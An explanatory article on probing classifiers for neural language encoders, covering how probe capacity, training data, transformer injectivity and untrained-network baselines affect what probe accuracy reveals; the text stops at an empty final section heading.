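# Can probing classifiers learn anything from anything? Probe capacity, training data and untrained-model baselines

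## What does a probe's accuracy tell us?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from the internal activations of a larger neural network. Suppose a language model turns each word of a sentence into a list of a thousand numbers. A person can't tell a noun from a verb by looking at these lists, but a researcher can train a classifier to try. The researcher collects sentences in which linguists have already marked the nouns and verbs, runs them through the network, and trains the classifier to predict the marks from the numbers. If the classifier is right 97% of the time on new sentences, its accuracy may reflect what the network has learned about nouns and verbs, but some of it may come from what the classifier itself learned from hundreds of thousands of marked words.

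The network under study is called the encoder, and its weights stay fixed while the probe trains. A representation is the list of numbers the encoder produces at a given layer for an input. The probe is trained on labelled examples, called the probe training data ("auxiliary data" in some older papers). A probe's capacity is the range of functions it can fit. It depends on the probe's form, its size and any regularisation (constraints that discourage the probe from fitting its examples too closely).

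Much of the evidence comes from two generations of language encoder. The older is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, at each word. In *Deep contextualized word representations*, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) built ELMo from two LSTM language models, one that reads left to right and predicts the next word, and one that reads right to left and predicts the previous word. The newer is the transformer, which processes all the words together. Each layer uses self-attention to recompute every word's vector from a weighted mix of the vectors around it. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer, also called BERT, to fill in blanked-out words from the context on both sides.

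These encoders produce a separate vector for every occurrence of a word. Earlier "static" word embeddings had one vector per vocabulary entry, so *back* had the same vector in "a back seat" and "back the bill". Linguists call the vocabulary entry a word type and each occurrence a word token. According to Hockenmaier and Steedman's *CCGbank*, the Wall Street Journal text on which researchers usually train their probes has 929,552 tokens but only 44,210 types.

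### The setup of one experiment

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, asked which training task teaches an encoder the most grammar. They trained LSTMs on translation, language modelling and two other tasks, then froze the weights. They ran the Wall Street Journal portion of the Penn Treebank, a corpus with a grammatical tag on every word, through each frozen encoder. They built the probe's data by pairing each word's hidden state at one layer with the word's tag. The probe received one hidden state at a time, never the sentence, and returned a probability for each possible tag. They trained the probe on sections 2 to 21 of the corpus, used section 22 to decide when to stop, and tested on section 23, which is the standard division.

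Their probe was a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer of 1,000 units. The common alternative is a linear probe, which computes softmax(*Ah* + *b*) for a representation *h*. Each row of the matrix *A* contains one tag's weights, one for each number in *h*. The weighted sum, plus a constant from *b*, is that tag's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With constants omitted for brevity, an MLP probe computes softmax(*W*₂ *g*(*W*₁*h*)), where *g* sets negative values to zero. This intermediate step lets the probe respond to combinations that no single weighted sum can express, such as one activation being high only while another is low.

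With 1,000 activations and 45 tags, a linear probe has about 45,000 weights, while Zhang and Bowman's MLP has a little over a million, more than one for every word in its training set.

### The two tagging tasks

Part-of-speech tagging assigns each word token a grammatical class. The Penn Treebank uses 45 tags, which are finer than the categories taught in school. Zhang and Bowman give the example of verbs, which have different tags for different tenses and forms.

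| Word | Tag | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | RB | adverb |
| she | PRP | personal pronoun |
| was | VBD | verb, past tense |
| running | VBG | verb, *-ing* form |
| the | DT | determiner |
| office | NN | noun, singular or mass |

*Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) lists six different part-of-speech tags for *back* alone. Only 14% of the word types in the Wall Street Journal corpus take more than one tag, but these words are common and make up 55% of the tokens. Even so, one tag usually dominates, and giving each word its most frequent tag in the training data, without looking at the sentence, is right about 92% of the time. Good taggers reach about 97%, roughly the same as humans. A lookup table could therefore account for all but about five points of a probe's 97% accuracy on this task.

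Supertagging, the other task in Zhang and Bowman's study, leaves more room. It assigns each word a category, or supertag, from Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) that specifies what the word combines with. The basic categories include `S` for a sentence and `NP` for a noun phrase. A category `X/Y` needs a `Y` on its right to make an `X`, and `X\Y` needs a `Y` on its left. Hockenmaier and Steedman, who converted the Penn Treebank into this format, give the example "I give them money". The pronouns and *money* are each an `NP`, and *give* is `((S\NP)/NP)/NP`. It takes *them* on its right, then *money* on its right, then *I* on its left to form a sentence. A verb with a single object would be `(S\NP)/NP`.

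The tag on one word therefore describes a good part of the sentence around it. Zhang and Bowman count 1,327 such tags in the corpus, and the word *as* appears with 130 of them in the training sections. In their experiments, the most-frequent-tag baseline reached only 71.6% accuracy.

### What early authors read into the score

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, traces it to work on static word embeddings in 2015. In one of those studies, *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) used linear classifiers to predict part of speech, gender, case, tense and other properties in up to seven languages. These classifiers divide the vector space into convex regions, one per class, so Köhn took high accuracy to mean that the members of a class lie together in one region. For each task, Köhn also computed the score from giving every word its most frequent label, and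 treated it as an approximate upper bound because a static embedding cannot change with context. The same score is a minimum baseline for ELMo or BERT, whose embeddings do change with context.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers because they measure each layer of a network without disturbing it. They probed image classifiers and found that the probes' error fell with depth. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, it fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured. Later layers are computed from earlier ones, so they cannot hold more information about the image. Alain and Bengio therefore concluded that the probes were measuring how usable the information had become. They also warned that a probe with too many features could overfit, which would make its readings meaningless.

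Researchers studying sentence vectors also began to draw conclusions from a probe's failure. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) tested whether a classifier could recover a sentence's length, its words and their order from a single vector. They reasoned that if no classifier can be trained to predict a property from the vector, the vector does not encode that property, with the important qualification that it may encode it in a form that isn't useful.

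Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, extended the approach to ten tasks, including predicting the tense of the main verb and the depth of the parse tree. They wrote that success at the tense task means the encoder is "storing readable tense information". They kept target verb forms from appearing in both the training and the test data, so a probe could not pass by memorising verbs. But they also chose tasks for which they could build large training sets (100,000 sentences each), so that they could train MLP probes with many parameters in case the encoder stored a property in a non-linear form. Later critics worry about combining large training sets with probes that have many parameters.

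Belinkov finds that researchers in this period had no settled vocabulary for interpreting a probe's accuracy. They took a high score as evidence of the "quality" of a representation, or of the "readability" or "extractability" of information in it, often without defining the term. They took a low score to mean that the property was missing or unusable. Some also treated a high score as a clue to how the encoder performs its own task.

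### The worry

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) states the objection in its most general form. If a representation is a lossless encoding of the input, meaning that the sentence can be reconstructed exactly from it, then a probe with enough capacity and enough labelled examples could learn any task from it. The probe could, in effect, reconstruct the sentence and then tag it as an ordinary tagger would. The text itself is the limiting case, since ordinary taggers reach 97% accuracy from it and no one takes this as evidence that the text has learned grammar.

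Adi and colleagues tested a classifier on sentence vectors that held no record of word order, because each was just the average of the vectors of the words in the sentence. Given this average and the vectors of two words from the sentence, the classifier was still right 70% of the time about which word came first, against 50% for guessing. They attributed this to the tendency of some words to precede others in natural language, which the classifier had learned from its training examples. They also found that a careless choice of negative examples in their word-content task pushed classifiers to memorise which words usually had the answer "yes", so they redesigned the data to prevent it.

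Two later findings strengthened the objection. Zhang and Bowman reported that an LSTM with random weights came within three points of their best trained encoder at part-of-speech tagging, and Hewitt and Liang showed that some popular probes could also learn tags assigned to words at random.

The accuracy a paper reports depends on the encoder *f*, the data *D*ₒ it was trained on, the probe *g* and the probe's data *D*ₚ. Belinkov writes this as PERF(*g*, *f*, *D*ₒ, *D*ₚ), but the conclusion in the abstract is usually about *f* alone. Belinkov asks what to make of a score of 87.8. We can't tell whether that is high or low, or which of the four explains it, without a comparison that changes the encoder and keeps the rest fixed, or the reverse.

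### Three different claims

The force of the objection depends on what a probe's accuracy is meant to show. Papers have used accuracy to support at least three claims: that the representation contains information about a property, that this information is easy to extract, and that the encoder uses it.

Presence is the weakest of these. It means that the mutual information between representation and property is above zero, so knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. A strong probe that beats guessing on held-out text is good evidence of presence, but presence was rarely in doubt. A lossless representation contains whatever the sentence contains, including everything needed to work out the parts of speech, and so does the raw text. Even the averaged vectors carry some information about word order in this sense, because knowing which words are there helps in guessing how they were arranged.

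Information may be present in a representation even when a probe fails to find it. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder so that a second network could rebuild the sentence from its output. One would expect the words to be recoverable from that output, but their MLP probe identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contained only 17.5% of the time. They suggested that the information might be there in a form too complex for the probe to extract.

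Information is easy to extract when it is laid out so that a probe needs little data, computation or capacity to recover it. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file in hexadecimal code. The printout contains at least as much information, but only the photograph helps a person decide whether to run. Ease of extraction is closer than the mere presence of information to what most people want to know about an encoder, but it is also harder to separate from what the probe learned by itself. If an MLP with a million weights reaches 97% after training on the whole treebank, the cause could be a convenient layout, or it could be the size of the probe and the amount of training data. Anyone who claims that information is easy to extract therefore has to specify the probe and the number of training examples, and support the claim with a comparison under the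 same conditions.

An encoder uses a piece of information if its output would be different without it. The probe's capacity has almost no bearing on this, because the encoder finished training before the probe existed and nothing the probe computes feeds back into it. Properties can also be decodable by accident. Adi and colleagues could predict sentence length from their averaged word vectors with 45% to 65% accuracy, against a baseline of 20%, although nothing had trained the average to record length. They attributed this mainly to the fact that averaging more word vectors tends to produce a shorter vector. Using a linear probe would not prevent a researcher from mistaking decodability for use, though some early authors thought linear probes did reveal what a network uses. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene on the representation and observe the encoder's output. In one such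 study, cited by Belinkov, Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from a language model's representations. A high probing score beforehand did not necessarily mean a large drop in the model's performance afterwards.

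## Under what conditions can a probe learn any task?

Hewitt and Liang claim that a probe could learn any task if the representation is lossless, the probe is expressive enough and there are enough labelled examples. Transformer representations are nearly lossless, and a large enough MLP is expressive enough. But for most possible functions there aren't enough labelled examples, so the claim is much weaker in practice than it sounds.

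### Does the representation keep the whole sentence?

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proved what follows if it does. Let *S* be a random sentence, *T* its label (say, the part of speech of its first word) and *R* the encoder's representation. The entropy H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(*T* | *S*) is the uncertainty that remains once the sentence is known. Their difference is the mutual information, I(*T*; *S*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *S*). Applying a function to data cannot increase the information the data hold about anything else. The proof needs only this standard fact, called the data-processing inequality.

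1. The encoder computes the representation from the sentence by a fixed function, *R* = *f*(*S*), so I(*T*; *R*) ≤ I(*T*; *S*).
2. Assume that *f* never gives two sentences the same representation. Then an inverse function *f*⁻¹ exists that leads from each representation back to its sentence.
3. Applying *f*⁻¹ is also processing, so I(*T*; *f*⁻¹(*R*)) ≤ I(*T*; *R*). But *f*⁻¹(*R*) is just *S*, so I(*T*; *S*) ≤ I(*T*; *R*).
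4. Each quantity is at most as large as the other, so I(*T*; *R*) = I(*T*; *S*).

Suppose a language has four equally likely sentences, two that begin with a noun and two that begin with a verb, and the label is the first word's part of speech. The label has one bit of entropy and the sentence determines it, so their mutual information is one bit. Any encoder that gives the four sentences different vectors preserves that bit, even if it picks the vectors at random. If the encoder gives just one noun sentence and one verb sentence the same vector, the label is equally likely to be noun or verb given that vector. That vector occurs half the time, so the mutual information between vector and label falls to half a bit.

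The theorem covers every label and every encoder, trained or untrained, that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that it makes little sense to probe BERT's vectors to measure how much information about syntax they contain, since they always contain as much as the sentence does. They also concluded that anyone who wants to estimate that information should use the strongest probe available.

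The result depends on the assumption in step 2, which Pimentel and colleagues call mild. They argue that two sentences are infinitesimally unlikely to share a vector, because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many points in the vector space. This shows that every sentence could have its own vector, but not that an encoder gives it one. The same argument would apply equally well to an encoder that returned the same vector for every input.

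Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, closed this gap for decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. ("Injective" means that different inputs always have different outputs.) They take two different prompts and treat the distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the network's weights. With the usual components, this function is real-analytic, a kind of smoothness which implies that the distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so with probability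 one no two of these prompts share a vector. Gradient descent changes the distribution of the weights but can't give such a set positive probability, so the property still holds after training.

They also looked for collisions among 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, and found none in any model or layer they tested. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, appended every vocabulary token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

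These results are weaker than "lossless" may suggest. Distinct vectors can be very close together. At the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001. The proof also treats weights and activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, while a computer stores each in a few bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible values. With Llama-3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber those values once they are about 3,900 tokens long, so some must collide, though nearly all such prompts are gibberish. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number, mostly in deeper layers, with activations rounded to 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested 4 bits and found no collisions, but they compressed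 the weights rather than the activations.

The guarantee is also limited to sequences of real tokens. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary numerical inputs, because steps such as normalisation can turn different inputs into the same output. The paper also distinguishes invertibility in theory from an inversion function that someone can find in practice.

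Nikolaou and colleagues found a way to decode a prompt from a model's activations, which they call SIPIT. It starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the network until one produces the observed vector. It then fixes that token and repeats the search at each later position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. But SIPIT can run the network as often as needed to check its guesses, whereas a probe would have to learn any such decoding from vectors and labels alone.

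### What a single vector can leave out

SIPIT also needs the vectors at all positions, while a tagging probe usually receives only one. In a decoder, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point. *Love* therefore has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" and "love your neighbour", although it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. No probe, whatever its size or amount of training data, can tag both correctly from that vector.

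In a decoder, only the last position attends to the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but they leave to future work an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it. In BERT, every position attends to the whole sentence. Pimentel and colleagues assume that each word's vector is unique to its sentence and position, in which case any one word's vector determines the entire sentence. For BERT this remains an assumption, since Nikolaou and colleagues' 2025 proof covers only decoders.

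Pooling, which combines the vectors of many words into one, can lose information. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average if each word has a static vector, so no probe can tell from the average who bit whom. It can only guess from general tendencies, as Adi and colleagues' classifier did for word order. Averaging a transformer's output vectors loses less information, because those vectors change when the word order changes.

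### Can the probe express the function?

The classic result for MLPs is the universal approximation theorem, which Pimentel and colleagues credit to Cybenko. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes if it has enough hidden units, but the theorem sets no upper limit on how many it may need.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, calculated how many weights are enough for the easier job of fitting a finite set of examples. A network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels on *n* distinct examples of *d* numbers each. The first *d* weights project the examples onto a line, in a direction chosen so that no two land on the same point. Each of the *n* hidden units has its own threshold, so the units switch on one after another along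 the line. The *n* output weights are set in turn so that the output matches each example's label. For the 929,552 tokens of the Wall Street Journal corpus and representations of 1,000 numbers, this comes to 1,860,104 weights, compared with a little over a million in Zhang and Bowman's MLP. The comparison gives only a sense of scale because, unlike the MLP, the constructed network has a hidden unit for every example and all its units share the same input weights.

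A linear probe is far more limited. In 1965, Thomas Cover published an exact count of the yes/no labelings it can fit. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) reviews and extends that count. Without a bias term (the added constant), a linear probe divides the space with a flat surface, or hyperplane, through the origin, and answers yes on one side and no on the other. There are 2ᴺ ways to label *N* points in *d* dimensions, and C(*N*, *d*) is the number of these that hyperplanes through the origin can produce.

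Cover's argument, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) presents it, adds the points one at a time. Take a labelling that some hyperplane achieves, and add a new point. Perhaps one can turn the hyperplane until it passes through the new point without crossing any old one. A slight tilt either way then puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise the old points already dictate the new point's side, and the old labelling gives rise to one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(*N*, *d* − 1) labellings double. Therefore C(*N* + 1, *d*) = C(*N*, *d*) + C(*N*, *d* − 1), and the solution is

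C(*N*, *d*) = 2 × Σ (*N* − 1 choose *k*), with *k* running from 0 to *d* − 1.

For three points in a plane, the formula gives 2 × (1 + 2) = 6 of the 8 labellings. If the points lie in directions 0°, 60° and 120° from the origin, the two impossible labellings are those that give the middle point a different label from the other two.

Dividing the formula by 2ᴺ gives the share of labellings that a linear probe can fit, which equals the chance of getting fewer than *d* heads in *N* − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions and 4,096 points, there are only 4,095 tosses, so 4,096 heads are impossible and the probe can fit every labelling. With 8,192 points, there are 8,191 tosses, and getting fewer than 4,096 heads means getting more tails than heads, which happens exactly half the time. The share falls abruptly around this point, from about 98% for 8,000 points to about 1% for 8,400. A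 bias term acts as one more dimension, which moves the two thresholds to 4,097 and 8,194 points.

The count assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. *Capacity of Group-invariant Linear Readouts from Equivariant Representations* (2021) notes that points drawn from an ordinary Gaussian distribution satisfy this with probability one. The activations of a real network may not, because they can concentrate in a few directions. Häberle and Bölcskei show that a linear classifier can then fit fewer labellings. In their extension, the classifier can be relied on to fit half of all labellings only when the number of points is at most twice the smallest dimension spanned by any sizeable part of the data. If a tenth of an encoder's vectors lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, that maximum would be no more than 100 points, even if each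 vector had 4,096 activations.

Cover's formula therefore limits how many arbitrary yes/no labels a linear probe can fit. For a probe on 4,096 activations, the treebank has over a hundred times more tokens than that limit. An MLP has no such fixed limit, since one can always add hidden units.

### Fitting labels and predicting new ones

Probing papers report accuracy on text the probe did not see in training, and the ability to fit arbitrary labels does not by itself raise that accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one and trained standard networks as usual. One was an MLP with a single hidden layer and 1.2 million weights, close in size to Zhang and Bowman's probe. It reached 99.34% on the training images and 10.61% on the test images, where guessing gives 10%. When trained on the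 true labels, the same network also fitted its training set almost perfectly but scored about 50% on the test images.

So training can fit arbitrary labels, at least for a network of this size, but the fit doesn't help predict labels for new data. The exception is when each word type keeps one random label, because a probe can then apply the labels it memorised to the same words in new sentences. Regularisation can prevent a network from fitting random labels at all. AlexNet, one of the image networks, failed to converge on them when the experimenters added weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

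For linear probes, Cover's theory connects the two abilities. Suppose we pick at random one of the labellings that a linear probe can fit, then add a new point. The training data do not determine the point's label if one separating hyperplane puts it on the yes side and another puts it on the no side. In high dimensions, the chance of this stays close to one until the number of examples reaches 2*d*, twice the number of dimensions. Beyond that, it is 1/(*β* − 1), where *β* is the number of examples per dimension.

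| Training examples, with 4,096 dimensions | Labellings a linear probe can fit | Chance that a new point's label stays open |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | all | almost 100% |
| 8,192 | half | about 98% |
| 12,288 | almost none | about 50% |
| 20,480 | almost none | about 25% |
| 45,056 | almost none | about 10% |

When a probe can fit nearly any labelling of its training examples, those examples hardly constrain its predictions on other inputs. Once there are enough examples to constrain those predictions, the probe can no longer fit most labellings, so a good fit is informative.

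### A task that examples do not give away

A large MLP never reaches the stage at which it can't fit its data, so its accuracy on new inputs depends on whether the examples point towards the right function. Parity is a simple case in which they may not. Take strings of 20 bits, and let the label be 1 if the number of ones is odd. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 strings. The string itself serves as the representation, so it loses nothing. An MLP can express the function with about 20 hidden units, each of which switches on when the count of ones passes a certain value. (A linear probe can't express it even for two bits.)

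Suppose a probe memorises 1% of the strings, about 10,486, and guesses on the rest. It is right on the 1% it has seen and on half of the other 99%, so its overall accuracy is 50.5%. On new strings, its accuracy is 50%. Similarity between strings doesn't help, because changing any single bit flips the label, so copying the label of a string one bit away would always give the wrong answer.

Yet 10,486 examples are plenty for a learner with the right assumptions. If the learner is built on the assumption that the label is the parity of some unknown subset of the bits, each example gives a linear equation (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0) for which bits belong to the subset, and twenty independent equations identify the subset. Whether the data are sufficient therefore depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the task. Without any assumptions, no number of examples is enough to predict the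 label of an unseen string, because exactly half of the labellings that agree with the examples give that string a 1.

The exception is a learner that has seen every input. A probe could see every input in a set of a million strings, but it couldn't see every possible sentence, because even a vocabulary of only 44,210 word types allows about 10⁹³ sequences of 20 words.

### Information that no practical probe can reach

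Some learner succeeds on parity, but no efficient learner that has only the examples can learn a cryptographic hash. Suppose a sentence's label is the first bit of its hash, computed with a fixed secret key. The sentence determines the label, so the mutual information between them is about one bit, the most a yes/no label allows. By Pimentel and colleagues' theorem, every lossless representation of the sentence also contains that bit. A large enough network could compute the hash from the sentence, because a hash is a fixed series of simple operations on bits. But if the hash is secure, no efficient procedure can tell its outputs from coin tosses, even after seeing many inputs with their outputs. An efficiently trained probe therefore can't beat guessing on new sentences, since doing so would distinguish the outputs from coin tosses.

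Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use a similar example to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure for an observer with limited computation. Intercepted coded messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't decrypt them. Xu and colleagues restrict the observer to a chosen family of predictors and measure how much the data improve the family's best prediction. Decrypting a message increases its information on this measure, whereas, by the data-processing inequality, no processing can increase mutual information.

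The gap between the two measures can be almost as large as the data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) considers generators that stretch a short random seed into a long string. The string has no more entropy than the seed, but for any observer limited to polynomial time (roughly, feasible computations), it has nearly as much entropy as coin tosses of the same length.

*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that an encoder can make information more usable without adding any. Anything training adds for a probe to find must be usable information in this sense.

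### Which version of the claim is true?

"A probe can learn anything from anything" is true if it means only that a suitable probe exists. For any finite set of distinct representations and any labels on them, some probe fits the labels perfectly. If the representation is lossless, some function also maps it to the correct label for every sentence, including sentences nobody has written yet. Hewitt and Liang claim no more than this, since they require a "sufficiently expressive" probe and "enough" data without limiting either.

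The claim that a probe can learn any task is false if it means that a given probe, trained on a given treebank, would score well on new text whatever the task. A probe that only memorises fails on parity, every practical probe fails on a keyed hash, and any probe on a decoder's vector for *love* fails when that word starts a sentence. High accuracy on unseen text therefore shows that the label follows some regularity, and that this probe could learn it from these vectors with this many examples.

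The objection to probing still holds, because it doesn't depend on the claim that a probe can learn any task. Researchers probe for parts of speech and similar properties rather than hashes, and ordinary taggers learn those properties from the text alone. For such tasks, the probe may well find the regularity by itself, using only a distinct and reasonably well-spread vector from the encoder for each word in its context. A network with random weights can supply much of that, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof applies even before training begins.

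## What information does an untrained network already carry?

An untrained network's weights are random, but they stay the same for every sentence, so the same sentence always produces the same vectors and similar sentences tend to produce similar ones. A probe can learn from the information about the input that remains in these vectors. Zhang and Bowman's probe, for example, tagged words almost as well from an untrained LSTM as from trained encoders.

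Researchers use "untrained" for two different designs. In one, every weight is random, including the word embeddings. In the other, only the upper layers are random, and they receive pretrained word embeddings. For example, the "untrained runs" in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) randomise the weights inside each transformer block but keep the trained input embeddings. A good probing score in the second design may be due to the embeddings rather than the random layers.

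### Random projections preserve distances

The simplest random layer multiplies its input by a matrix of random numbers, an operation called a random projection. Each output is a randomly weighted sum of the input's entries. For any two input vectors, the squared difference in any one output is, on average, proportional to the squared distance between the vectors. A single output gives a poor estimate of that distance, but thousands of outputs together give a good one.

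Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, connect the use of such projections in machine learning with the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a sufficient number of outputs. One standard form of the lemma concerns *n* points and a suitably scaled random projection to *k* dimensions. If

*k* ≥ 6 ln *n* / (*ε*²/2 − *ε*³/3),

then, with probability at least 1 − 1/*n*, the projection changes no squared distance between two of the points by more than a fraction *ε*.

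For the 44,210 word types in the Wall Street Journal corpus, ln *n* is about 10.7. With *ε* = 0.2, the denominator is about 0.0173, so 3,703 dimensions are enough to keep all 977 million distances between pairs of words within 11% of their original values. The formula doesn't include the vectors' original number of dimensions.

In trained embeddings, *dog* lies closer to *cat* than to *because*, and a random projection preserves this similarity for the probe to use. Random embeddings all lie about equally far apart, so projecting them preserves the identity of each word but no similarity between words. A probe can then learn the usual tag of each word in its training data, but it can tag a new word only from context.

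### Recurrence leaves a fading trace

A random recurrent network adds information about earlier words. Engineers have used this since the early 2000s in reservoir computing, where they feed a signal into a fixed random network, the reservoir, and train only a linear readout of its state. The readout is in effect a linear probe on an untrained encoder, although the aim is to build a predictor that takes little compute to train.

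Wieting and Kiela describe one type, the echo state network. At each word it computes a new state *h*ₜ from the word's embedding *e*ₜ and the previous state, using two random matrices, *V* and *W*. Without the non-linear step, this is *h*ₜ = *Ve*ₜ + *Wh*ₜ₋₁. Substituting the same formula for each earlier state gives

*h*ₜ = *Ve*ₜ + *WVe*ₜ₋₁ + *W*²*Ve*ₜ₋₂ + …

Every earlier word is still in the sum, multiplied by *W* once for each step since it occurred. The previous word and the one before it are therefore multiplied by different powers of *W*, so a probe can learn to tell them apart.

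Whether the old terms fade depends on the spectral radius of *W*, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If it is 0.8, a word's contribution shrinks to roughly 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of its original size after ten steps. If it is 0.4, about 0.01% is left. A radius below one usually ensures the "echo state property", which means the state depends only on the inputs so far and old influences die out. LSTMs also have gates that control what enters and leaves the state, and Wieting and Kiela say it is unclear whether a random LSTM has the echo state property.

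### Residual connections carry the input upwards

A transformer has no recurrent state, but it has another route for its input. Each block adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, an arrangement called a residual connection. After *L* blocks, the vector at a given position is

*h*_L = *h*₀ + *F*₁ + *F*₂ + … + *F*_L,

where *h*₀ is the token's embedding and each *F* is what one block added. The embedding is a term in this sum at every layer, whatever the weights inside the blocks.

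Suppose 24 random blocks each add a vector as long as the embedding, in unrelated directions. The sum of the embedding and these vectors is then about √25 = 5 times as long as the embedding, and its cosine similarity with the embedding is about 0.2. Two unrelated vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the embedding is still easy to detect. Real transformers also rescale their vectors with normalisation steps, which changes these figures but doesn't stop the embedding from reaching later layers.

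*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a weak remnant of this sort in much larger models. The study's method searches for small groups of activations that pick out a recognisable feature. As a control, the search was repeated on Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B with all weights randomised, including the embeddings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the random models scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68, and the trained ones 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that pass through the random layers. Only 11 of 175 features reached the study's threshold of 0.75 in the random Mistral, and none did in the other two random models. The random-model results come from a single random draw per model.

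### Trained embeddings under random layers

The main experiments on language date from 2018 and 2019, and the field has since moved on from the encoders they tested. Conneau and colleagues gave all their sentence encoders the same trained fastText embeddings, with 300 numbers per word. One encoder was a two-layer LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions and uses max pooling, which keeps each activation's highest value across the sentence. The table compares this encoder's probing accuracy with random weights, its accuracy after training on English-French translation, and the accuracy from averaging the embeddings.

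| Property to predict | Guessing | Averaged embeddings | Random LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| Top-level phrase structure | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
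| Depth of the parse tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Two clauses swapped | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |
| One word replaced by another | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

The embeddings alone account for the result on tense. Trained embeddings differ between past and present forms, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs. Averaging the embeddings is therefore enough to predict tense, and neither version of the LSTM improves on this by as much as half a point. However, averaging discards word order, so its accuracy is close to chance at detecting swapped neighbouring words, a task on which the random LSTM reaches 70.6%.

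Other random encoders did worse. When Conneau and colleagues used the LSTM's last state instead of max pooling, the probe identified the word only 43.8% of the time and could not detect swapped neighbouring words at all, as one would expect if traces of earlier words fade. With a random convolutional network, which combines words in short overlapping windows, the probe scored 17.1% on the word task, far below the 91.6% it scored with an average of the same embeddings. Random layers can thus make information much harder to extract than it was from their input.

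Conneau and colleagues could not explain why the untrained LSTM scored 73.3% at detecting when a word had been replaced, such as *ploy* with *spoonful*. The replacement can be anywhere in the sentence, so knowing the positions of words shouldn't help. Training made hardly any difference, and six of the seven ways of training this LSTM left the score between 73.2% and 73.6%. The version without max pooling never exceeded 55.6%. Wieting and Kiela's random LSTM also used max pooling but scored only 49.7% on the same task.

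A flaw in the pooling may be the cause. Programs that process sentences in batches pad the shorter ones with zeros, and Wieting and Kiela found that some published results came from encoders that included these zeros when taking the maximum. A zero then replaces any activation that is negative throughout the sentence. In one sentiment dataset, this affected 23% of the sentences, and 91% of those had the same label, so the zeros were a clue to the answer. Wieting and Kiela didn't trace the effect in the replaced-word task, so this explanation is only plausible. If it is right, other scores in the table may also be too high. On swapped neighbours, their random LSTM reached 55.2%, compared with 70.6% for Conneau and colleagues'.

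### How much do the random layers add?

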